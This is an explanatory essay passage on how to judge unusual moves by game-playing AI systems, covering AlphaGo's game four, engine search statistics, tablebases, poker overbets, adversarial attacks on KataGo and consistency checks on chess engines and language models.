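There is good evidence that the wedge was refutable. Redmond's and KataGo's analyses both support this, as Garlock and AI Sensei report. Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones in the match, said in June of that year that DeepMind had fixed the weakness and that the program would now answer the wedge and keep Black's advantage. But the correct answer, L10, was hard to find during the game, and one professional commentator admitted he had not seen it. Solomon still thought the wedge was Lee's best move, because Lee was behind and it gave AlphaGo the most chances to go wrong.

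Moves 37 and 78 had similarly low priors, but move 37 appears to be sound and move 78 appears to have a refutation. A low prior shows that a move is unusual relative to the policy network's training data, but not whether it is good.

According to Uberdude, another poster in the thread, Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee playing the wedge at less than 1 in 10,000. Uberdude suggested that this could explain the mistake at move 79. AlphaGo carries its analysis forward from one move to the next, so it has usually analyzed an expected reply extensively before the opponent plays it. It would have done very little analysis of the wedge beforehand, and it took only its usual minute or so to answer.

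This is a plausible account of why AlphaGo allowed the wedge, but it explains less about why AlphaGo answered it badly. Once the wedge was on the board, its prior no longer mattered, and the search could spend its full minute on replies. A poster called yoyoma objected that more time would probably not have helped, since AlphaGo's value estimate did not fall until move 87. If the network kept overrating the positions that followed, a search relying on it would have been unlikely to switch to a better reply.

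Averaging can further delay the recognition of trouble. Suppose a move has 1,000 visits with an average of 0.4, a 70% chance of winning, and the search then finds a reply that cuts the true value to −0.8, or 10%. After another 1,000 visits that all find this reply, the average is still −0.2, which an engine would display as 40%, because the average includes the earlier optimistic evaluations. Nobody outside DeepMind can say how much this contributed in game four, since the figure of about 70% that Hassabis gave for move 79 was the network's output, not the search average.

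The morning after the game, senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to work out what had happened. Silver, quoted by beSUCCESS, explained that a program that learns from self-play has holes in its knowledge, and that it is "hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". This gives a general reason for the failure but does not identify the pattern the network had evaluated incorrectly. Huang's later fix covered the position Lee had found, but such a fix gives little assurance about holes nobody has found yet.

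### Testing a move with an engine

The simplest test is to let the engine search for longer and watch the average and the visits. A sound unfamiliar move often gains visits while its average holds steady, like the one in the worked example. If the average keeps sinking as visits accumulate, the search is finding better replies and has probably not found the best one yet. If two moves keep switching order, they are probably nearly equal in value.

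Small differences in an engine's scores deserve little attention. In the forum thread *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, a player looked up a move that a professional had dismissed as incomprehensible. KataGo scored it at only −0.2%, and an alternative at +0.5%. A 5-dan amateur called kvasir replied that the alternative looked like overthinking and that KataGo scored it well only with enough simulations. He advised most players to trust the natural move. This seems right, since a gap of 0.7 percentage points is far smaller than the mistakes most players will make a few moves later.

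A second test is to play the suspicious reply on the board and start a new search from there. Suppose the original search has 100,000 simulations and, at each turn, 60% of them follow the favourite move. Only about 7,800 reach the position five turns down the main line. If the other conditions of the worked example hold, a reply with a prior of 0.0001 needs 10,000 simulations at that position before its first visit, so the search never tries it. In the new search, all 100,000 simulations start after the reply has been played, which also removes the lag in the average.

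Someone checking AlphaGo's position after move 78 could have played L10 and K10 in turn and compared the results. If the engine searches L10 little or not at all, a person or another program has to suggest it. Solomon's contribution shows that strong amateurs are useful for this even when they are much weaker than the engine. The analyst should force several replies, including crude ones, and follow each until the fighting is over. If the analyst stops mid-fight, the result depends on the value network's evaluation of that fight, which is what the analyst is trying to check.

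A second engine helps most when its errors differ from the first's. KataGo is a far stronger judge than the AlphaGo of 2016, and in 2026 it could still give the world's best players a handicap. According to Lantz's *go lives*, Shin Jinseo won two of three games against it that year when given a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move. But KataGo and AlphaGo both learned from self-play and use much the same search, so they may share errors. In chess, Stockfish and Leela use different search methods, so agreement between them is stronger evidence, although Stockfish's network learned partly from Leela's data. When two engines disagree, an analyst can follow both principal variations to the first position the engines rate differently and test that position.

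KataGo also gives several indications of uncertainty, including a lower confidence bound, which is a move's average value minus an allowance for how few visits it has had and how much the evaluations varied. The bound gives users some of the information about noise that a value estimate alone lacks. Suppose the evaluations after each move have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the bound is two standard errors below the average. An unfamiliar move with 50 visits and an average of 0.10 has a bound of 0.10 − 2 × 0.3/√50, or about 0.015. A familiar move with 5,000 visits and an average of 0.03 has a bound of about 0.022, so it ranks first. If the unfamiliar move's average is still 0.10 after 500 visits, its bound rises to about 0.073 and it ranks first instead.

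KataGo also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board, which Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* gives as a reason for its popularity in game analysis. The ownership map can show where an evaluation comes from. If a large group of stones has roughly even odds of survival, the win probability may depend mostly on whether that group survives, and the analyst knows which fight to play out. A confident map is weaker evidence, because the network may be confident about a group even when it is wrong.

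### What more search can and cannot correct

Search makes networks much stronger. In DeepMind's tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when its network alone played whichever move had the highest prior. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. Search can add this much strength only if it corrects many of the network's initial choices. A move that ranks first after a long search is therefore better supported than one that only has a high prior.

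Search statistics depend on the same network they are used to check. The policy network's outputs determine which moves are searched early, the value network's outputs determine which of those continue to be searched, and the final average is an average of the value network's outputs. If each evaluation has a random error of 0.3, averaging 10,000 independent ones cuts the error to 0.003. But if the network overrates every position of a certain kind by 0.10, as it might with a chess fortress or a group of Go stones that only looks alive, the average stays 0.10 too high after any number of visits. The lower confidence bound doesn't reveal this error, because it measures how much the evaluations vary, and they may all be wrong in the same way. Some attacks on Go programs succeed even against deep search.

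In 2016, AlphaGo's rollouts provided evidence partly separate from its value network. The moves in them were weak, but each rollout ended in a real score, and the rollouts' errors differed from the value network's. The version that combined the two won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol 100–0, so dropping them made sense for playing strength. It also meant that someone judging a single strange move had evidence almost entirely from one network.

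A search relies less on the network near the end of a game, because its continuations reach finished positions, where the rules determine the score. At move 37, with more than a hundred moves left, almost all continuations in even a very large search stop at unfinished positions that the network has to evaluate.

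## Exact solutions, and games where soundness depends on the opponent

When few enough pieces are left on a chessboard, a player can look up a strange move in a tablebase instead of relying on an engine's estimate. The tablebase holds the exact result of every such position with perfect play by both sides, so the player can learn whether the move wins, draws or loses. In games with hidden cards or secret plans, however, the value of a move depends on what else the player might have done and on the opponent.

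### Working backwards from the end

Programmers build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. For example, in one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces an empty pile has already lost. The player to move can win a pile of one, two or three by taking everything. A pile of four is lost, because every move leaves the opponent a pile they can win. The player to move can win a pile of five, six or seven by leaving four, and the pattern continues for larger piles.

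In chess, the program lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces and labels each checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then goes through the list, labeling a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until a pass adds no labels. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win from them. Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program has to complete the tables for those pieces first.

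This calculation covers every reply, not only the plausible ones, and doesn't depend on any player's skill or judgement. A programming error or a damaged file could still corrupt the table. Anyone can test for this by checking that each position's result and distance to mate agree with those of the positions one move later, much as one can check a formal proof by computer without trusting its author. Lichess offers free access to a complete tablebase for positions with up to seven pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, credits the tablebase to Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man.

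In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a position in which a king, rook and knight beat a king and two knights, but need 243 moves to force a decisive capture. Strong players who follow the moves cannot explain the purpose of most of them. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) describes the strategy in large tablebases as "far beyond human understanding". Yet every move in Stiller's line is certainly sound, because the position after it is still won. This is true only under the rules used in the calculation. In a tournament, the fifty-move rule makes the position a draw.

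### Testing engines against perfect play

Tablebases also let researchers measure how often an engine is wrong. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on every distinct legal position in nine kinds of three- and four-piece ending, except those where every move gave the same result. The four-piece endings supplied about 20.6 million positions. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that won slowly was still correct.

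| Leela's network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

With the strong network and a small search, Leela made one mistake in about 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endings. This is good evidence that training and search both bring an engine closer to perfect play. But the average counts easy and hard positions equally, and some groups were much harder. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the strong network without search made mistakes in about 2% of those draws. In this ending, it also made mistakes more often in positions whose distance from mate was rare. This fits the worry about positions that seldom came up in a program's training, although Haque and colleagues did not count how often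 each type did.

Some mistakes survived a fairly long search. In one position two king moves won and another only drew, but the network gave the drawing move both the highest prior and the highest value, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to change its choice. In another position the network's first choice was the winning pawn move, but the search switched to a drawing king move and was still wrong at 1,600 simulations. It settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700. Someone who stopped the search too early would have thought it had corrected the network's mistake.

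Later tests used harder positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines without search on endings of three to five pieces. Stockfish erred in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. These figures are a poor measure of Stockfish's playing strength, because it normally depends on a deep search, and a search of 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four groups where the researchers tried it.

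Go has no equivalent of a tablebase, because the board fills up during play. Some endgame puzzles can still be solved exactly, since safe stones divide the board into regions that a program can analyse one by one before it combines the results. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 composed puzzles, each of which White can win by half a point. With its strong network and a limit of 100 search visits, KataGo chose a winning move 74% of the time. More search helped at first, but the success rate fell as the limit rose towards 102,400 visits.

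One puzzle has only one winning move, which KataGo had not found after 200,000 visits. It estimated White's win rate at 30–34%, but the true figure was 100%. KataGo also played White against the solver from easier winning positions and kept the win in 90.8% of them. The puzzles show that a long search with stable statistics can be wrong near the end of a game, where a search depends least on its network. However, the puzzles are unusual, and a half-point error would rarely matter to a person reviewing a game.

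### Solved games

Chess and Go are too large to solve completely, but researchers have solved some smaller games. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) explains that an ultra-weak solution gives only the result of the starting position under perfect play. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures this result from the start, and a strong solution covers every position that can arise. Checkers and Othello have weak solutions, and both are draws under perfect play.

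Othello has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions, but a weak solution doesn't have to cover most of them. To prove that Black can draw, a program needs one good move for Black at each turn and an answer to every move by White. It then has to prove the same for White. Takizawa reduced the problem to a set of positions with 36 empty squares and solved those with a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program. He published the code and data so that others could check the result.

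A weak solution may only partly show how good an unfamiliar move is. If an opponent plays one, the solution provides a reply that secures at least a draw. This proves that the move does not win, but may not show whether it draws or loses. The solution needs only one good move at each turn for the player following it, so it may contain nothing about an unfamiliar move by that player.

### Why a bluff cannot be judged alone

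In chess, a player can judge a move by the position it leads to. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out that this fails when players have hidden information. The value of a bet in poker also depends on how the player would have acted with other cards, because that determines what an opponent can infer from the bet.

The usual standard for such games is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result, $v$, against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy $\sigma$ is the amount by which it can fall short of this guarantee:

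$$e(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

Here $u(\sigma, \tau)$ is the average result of playing $\sigma$ against $\tau$, and the minimum is the result against the opponent's best reply. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot. Ann is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a hopeless one, and Bob has a middling hand that beats only the hopeless one. Ann may bet $1,000 or check, in which case they show their cards. If she bets, Bob may call or fold. When he calls, he gains $1,100 against a bluff and loses $1,000 otherwise. If bluffs make up a share $q$ of Ann's bets, he breaks even when

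$$1100q = 1000(1-q), \qquad q = \tfrac{10}{21} \approx 48\%$$

Ann gets this balance by betting all her unbeatable hands and bluffing with 10 of every 11 hopeless ones. Bob's best answer is to call one bet in 11.

| Hands with which Ann bets $1,000 | Bob's best reply | Ann's average result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unbeatable, 10 in 11 hopeless | Calling and folding are equally good | $95.45 | $0 |
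| Unbeatable only | Always fold | $50 | $45.45 |
| Every hand | Always call | $50 | $45.45 |
| Hopeless only | Always call | −$450 | $545.45 |

If Ann never bets, she averages $50. If her only permitted bet were $100, the same calculation would give her $75 at equilibrium. The very large bet is therefore the best of these options, but only if she makes it with the right mixture of hands. The advantage also depends on her having hands that Bob cannot beat.

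Someone who sees Ann bluff once cannot tell which row of the table she is playing. At equilibrium, Bob folds 10 times in 11, so a bluff wins $100 ten times for every time it loses $1,000, and averages zero. Checking the same hopeless hand also averages zero. Neither choice is a mistake by itself, so Ann can only go wrong with this hand by bluffing too often or too rarely.

### Libratus's overbets

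An overbet is a bet larger than the pot. Noam Brown recalls, in the interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that before 2017 a professional might bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Professionals had good reason to distrust such bets from weak players. Ann's results in the last row of the table are very poor, although the bet is the same size as in the first row.

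Brown and Sandholm's paper on their program Libratus, *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018), describes three algorithms, none of which uses a neural network. Dharna and colleagues wrongly describe Libratus as a neural-network program. Before the match, the first algorithm computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of poker. During each hand, the second worked out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game the players had reached. The third filled gaps that opponents had found in the original strategy. The overbets came from calculating a balanced strategy, not from copying people.

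Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals and won by a large margin. Each evening the team gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held, whereas a player normally sees about a third of an opponent's cards. If the overbets had been mostly bluffs, the professionals could have seen the pattern in the log and called more often. Their loss despite this information is better evidence of low exploitability than the score alone, but it is not conclusive because Libratus was also repairing its strategy between sessions.

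Brown says the overbets put the experts in very difficult positions, and that they sometimes thought for five minutes while holding the second-best possible hand. He took this as a sign that the program was playing well. Long thinking is expected against a balanced bettor, because calling and folding are then equally good, but people also think for a long time when the stakes are high. The match tested the whole strategy and did not measure how much the overbets contributed. The later spread of overbets at high stakes is more informative, because players who copied a bad idea would lose their own money. Brown adds that professionals now train with poker programs.

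### Germany's fleets

Diplomacy has seven players, so an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a result, because the other players can combine against whoever follows it. The success of Diplodocus's naval opening as Germany depends heavily on who those players are. In Markus Zijlstra's account, France could for a time have attacked Germany's weak western border, but most French players did not, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. The opening also worked as an alliance proposal, which matters when players cannot talk.

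Suppose the naval opening earns 40% of the points when France leaves Germany alone and 5% when France attacks, while a conventional opening earns about 25% either way. If one French player in five attacks, the naval opening averages 33% and is clearly better. If half of them attack, it averages 22.5% and is worse. The two openings are equal when about 43% attack. Whether the naval opening is sound therefore depends on the group of players, and French players may learn to attack if it succeeds.

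The naval opening's results also vary widely around their average. With one attack in five games, their standard deviation is 14 percentage points, while the conventional opening's results hardly vary. Zijlstra says experience trains people to wait until they know who is friendly. Diplodocus learned to maximise its average result, so its training did not favour accepting a lower average for more consistent results. Zijlstra did adopt one habit from the program. When attacked, he now tries to take safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia before defending his home territory, and he says this helped him match the program's results for a long time in one tournament.

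### What a match result shows about one move

Recent claims of superhuman play in games with hidden information rest on matches against top players. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that their program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4. In Stratego, each side has 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the other. Ataraxos, built by Sokota and colleagues, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their program beat the online strategy game's two strongest players 189–67 and 32–18.

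These results are convincing evidence of overall strength, but they provide little information about any particular move. If the games were independent, 16 wins in 20 would be compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Suppose a certain bluff comes up once in 100 games and lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 2.5 points would take about 400 games that contain the bluff, or about 40,000 games in all.

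A spectacular loss is also weak evidence that a strategy is unsound. In Fog of War chess, Obscuro opens just under 1% of its games as Black with a pawn move that exposes its king to an unseen queen, and it can lose the king on White's second turn after that. Zhang and Sandholm think that most such losses are probably part of optimal play, since guarding against every hidden threat has its own drawbacks. Nobody has solved the game, so this remains a judgement. The two researchers measured how far Obscuro's chosen strategies were from equilibrium and found a typical gap worth about half a pawn, though this covers only the continuations the program had searched.

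In one of their examples, the best move depends on the opponent. White is slightly behind in an endgame and can sacrifice a rook to draw out the black king, then choose at random between two bishop moves, one of which will capture the king on the next turn. Black cannot know which to expect. The sacrifice wins at least half the time against anyone, so it is probably the best move against a perfect opponent. Against a weak player, White could expect to win more often by playing on quietly. Obscuro does not model its opponent, so it sacrifices the rook in either case.

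Programs can play the thousands of games needed to measure a rare move, but mostly against copies of themselves, and the results may not hold against other opponents. Ataraxos's search normally includes a penalty for departing too far from the policy the program learned in training. In one experiment, the program was rated 2,095 without search, 2,218 with its normal search, and 1,733 with the penalty removed. Sokota and colleagues explain that search without the penalty had found moves that exploited quirks of the program's own network and failed against others.

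Results against human opponents can mislead in a similar way if the opponents are weak or have no reason to look for flaws. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, won 42 of 50 counted games on a website in 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, few top players still used the site, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players. This account comes from the makers of a rival program, Ataraxos, but they tested their own program under harder conditions. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for every win.

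## Trying to refute the system: adversaries and consistency checks

A computer can search for a program's weaknesses in far more games than Niemeijer or any other person could play, and whoever checks its findings can be much weaker than the program. A club player may miss a forced mate in a complicated position but can play it through once someone points it out. Refuting a strong system therefore requires a way to find errors that are easy to recognise once found. Proposals to have two models argue in front of a weaker judge also rely on errors being easier to check than to find.

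### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program (the "adversary") solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary trained by playing against that version rather than against itself, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights directly.

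The adversary's network started from random values, so at first it would have lost almost every game to the latest KataGo. The team therefore trained it against an early, weak version first and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Later they also gradually increased how much search KataGo used.

The first adversary exploited a scoring technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains stray enemy stones. The adversary lured KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The team trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it learned a very different method,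 known as the cyclic attack.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 visits | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the patched KataGo and the last two for the original, which lost 97.3% of its games against the adversary at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Raising the search to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the adversary's win rate to 72%, though with only 50 games the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. A single move with that much search can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

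Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The adversary must therefore be winning by exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo.

### A mistake people can recognise

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the cyclic attack works. The adversary forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones make a closed ring, which the adversary then encircles from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere until the adversary captures it and wins the game.

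KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. This is a value error much like the one behind AlphaGo's move 79, and a spectator watching the displayed number gets almost no warning. But a person who knows the capture rule can tell that the ring is in danger by counting the empty points around it.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Without retraining, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

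KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw before. Such rings rarely form in ordinary use, so years of use had given little assurance that KataGo could handle them.

The attack shows that KataGo's estimates are unreliable in one kind of position, but it does not refute any particular unfamiliar move. A more direct test would start the adversary's games just after such a move. The analyst would then have to check whether the adversary won by exploiting that move or a later mistake.

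### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, after the first results came out, KataGo's developer David Wu began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a defended network, and the retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

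Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, gave a reason for the slow progress. The network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the final capture. This learning needed more cycles of training to spread back to earlier positions, so an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable well in advance.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary, for nine rounds. For the other, the team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, which failed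 on large rings.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
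| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from capturing back.

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already trained against, and one of the new adversaries became nearly harmless at 4,096 visits. But every defended program still lost often to some newly trained adversary. To a person, the cyclic attacks differ only in details such as the shape of the inner group and are about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against some versions protected it poorly against the next.

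The transformer's results rule out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent who builds such a ring. This is plausible, but they did not test a strong Go program trained without self-play.

### KataGo since 2024

No published attack seems to have targeted a KataGo network newer than May 2024. Training has continued, and KataGo's May 2026 release notes still include a request for volunteers to donate computing time. The current networks may resist the attack better, but Wu had already added positions from two newer attacks to the training in February 2024, and another cyclic adversary still won most of its games against the May 2024 network.

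KataGo is undoubtedly strong in ordinary play. Before winning a handicap match against it in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo said that people cannot beat a program in an even game. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that he planned to avoid fighting and protect a head start worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the deciding game as calm and territorial. Neither report mentions a cyclic attack, so the match is no evidence that KataGo has overcome its weakness to that attack.

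The first game did include an unfamiliar move. KataGo's second stone approached a corner from three spaces away, where people would normally play a closer approach or extend along the side. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about one point, but it made his month of preparation useless, and he lost the game. If his estimate is right, the move was slightly worse than perfect play but still a good practical choice against him.

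### Testing answers against each other

An adversary learns from wins and losses, so it needs a game or something like one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a test that works even when nobody knows any of the right answers. It uses rules of the form

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

Here the $x$'s are questions and the $y$'s are their unknown true answers. If the questions satisfy condition $P$, the true answers must satisfy condition $Q$. For example, Argentina could not win the 2026 football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gave it a 50% chance of winning should have given it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

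Many of these rules require two answers to be equal. When the answers differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the gap between them. For example, if a system rates two equivalent positions at 80% and 40%, at least one rating is off by 20 percentage points or more, whatever the true value is.

### Four tests in chess

Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to Leela, searching 400 positions for each evaluation.

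1. Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value of the position.
2. Board transformations: without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.
3. Position mirroring: if White and Black swap positions, including whose turn it is, each side should inherit the other's chances.
4. Recommended moves: playing the move Leela considers best should leave its evaluation nearly unchanged.

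For the board transformations, the researchers generated 200,000 positions without pawns, applied all seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The other tests each used 400,000 positions from a database of games. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.5 corresponds to 25 percentage points of expected score.

| Test | Positions | Difference over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
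|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures were rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120. The rates for different tests are not directly comparable, because taking the largest of seven differences gives a position more chances to fail, and positions without pawns are uncommon in real games.

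In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, Re8. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%. Comparing the two estimates reveals an error, but not whether the first was too high, the second was too low, or Black had a better move. A weaker player can confirm that Re8 was a blunder by checking on the board that it allowed White to force mate.

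Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 positions, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the test and the size of the difference. Fluri and colleagues plotted the number of failures against the amount of search on logarithmic scales and found a nearly straight line. At those rates, halving the failures takes about 2.1 to 3.7 times as much search.

Deliberately looking for failures also turned up more of them. For the board transformations, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most inconsistent positions it finds and varies them to make new ones. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, differences over 0.75 occurred in 0.01% of random positions and between 0.08% and 0.2% of those the algorithm produced.

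Stockfish also failed all four tests, but short searches may explain much of this. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Martin and colleagues repeated earlier consistency tests on Stockfish. Martin's team reproduced the failures at a depth of 10 half-moves but found the engine much more consistent in deeper searches. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth. If an engine rates two equivalent positions differently, a user should therefore let it search longer before concluding much from the gap.

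### Forecasts and legal judgements

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI language models that are now long out of date, on predictions about events years ahead. The models' forecasts had to obey four rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to one, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Some quantities can only move one way, as a world record for the 100 metres can only fall. Finally, Bayes' rule requires that for any two events

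$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$$

because both sides are the probability that $A$ and $B$ both happen. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
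| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent except on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this exception as a sign that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. Part of the difference between the tests comes from their scoring. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just 0.04 counts as a strong violation, whereas in the negation test the sum of the two probabilities must differ from one by more than 0.2. When the researchers repeated identical questions, they found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

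They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rewording failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the Bayes results did not improve. Because the samples are small, this is only weak evidence that a system can learn to pass a known check without becoming more consistent in general.

The legal tests covered decisions whose outcomes may never be known. If a court refuses bail, nobody can find out whether the suspect would have reoffended on release. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. People can see that these pairs of decisions are inconsistent without knowing the right decision for any suspect.

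A second legal model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model's predicted probability was already close to 50%. The test was far more effective when the researchers used access to the model's internals to find and reword the fact it weighted most heavily. This reversed half of its predictions of no violation, but only 7% of its predictions of a violation.

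### Language models as chess judges

Hu and colleagues ran similar tests on newer systems in November 2025. They asked six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score chess positions written out as text. All six did badly when the researchers rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. In the best result, only 10.6% of 500 pairs received scores within three pawns of each other. In 818 answers, a model rejected a legal rotated position, saying that one side had more than one king, so the errors often began with misreading the position.

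The models were more consistent when the researchers reflected the board from left to right, swapped the colours or described the position in ordinary language. Even so, 13.0% to 40.9% of pairs with two ordinary scores differed by more than three pawns, depending on the model. Five of the six models answered without a separate reasoning step, and newer models have since replaced them, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

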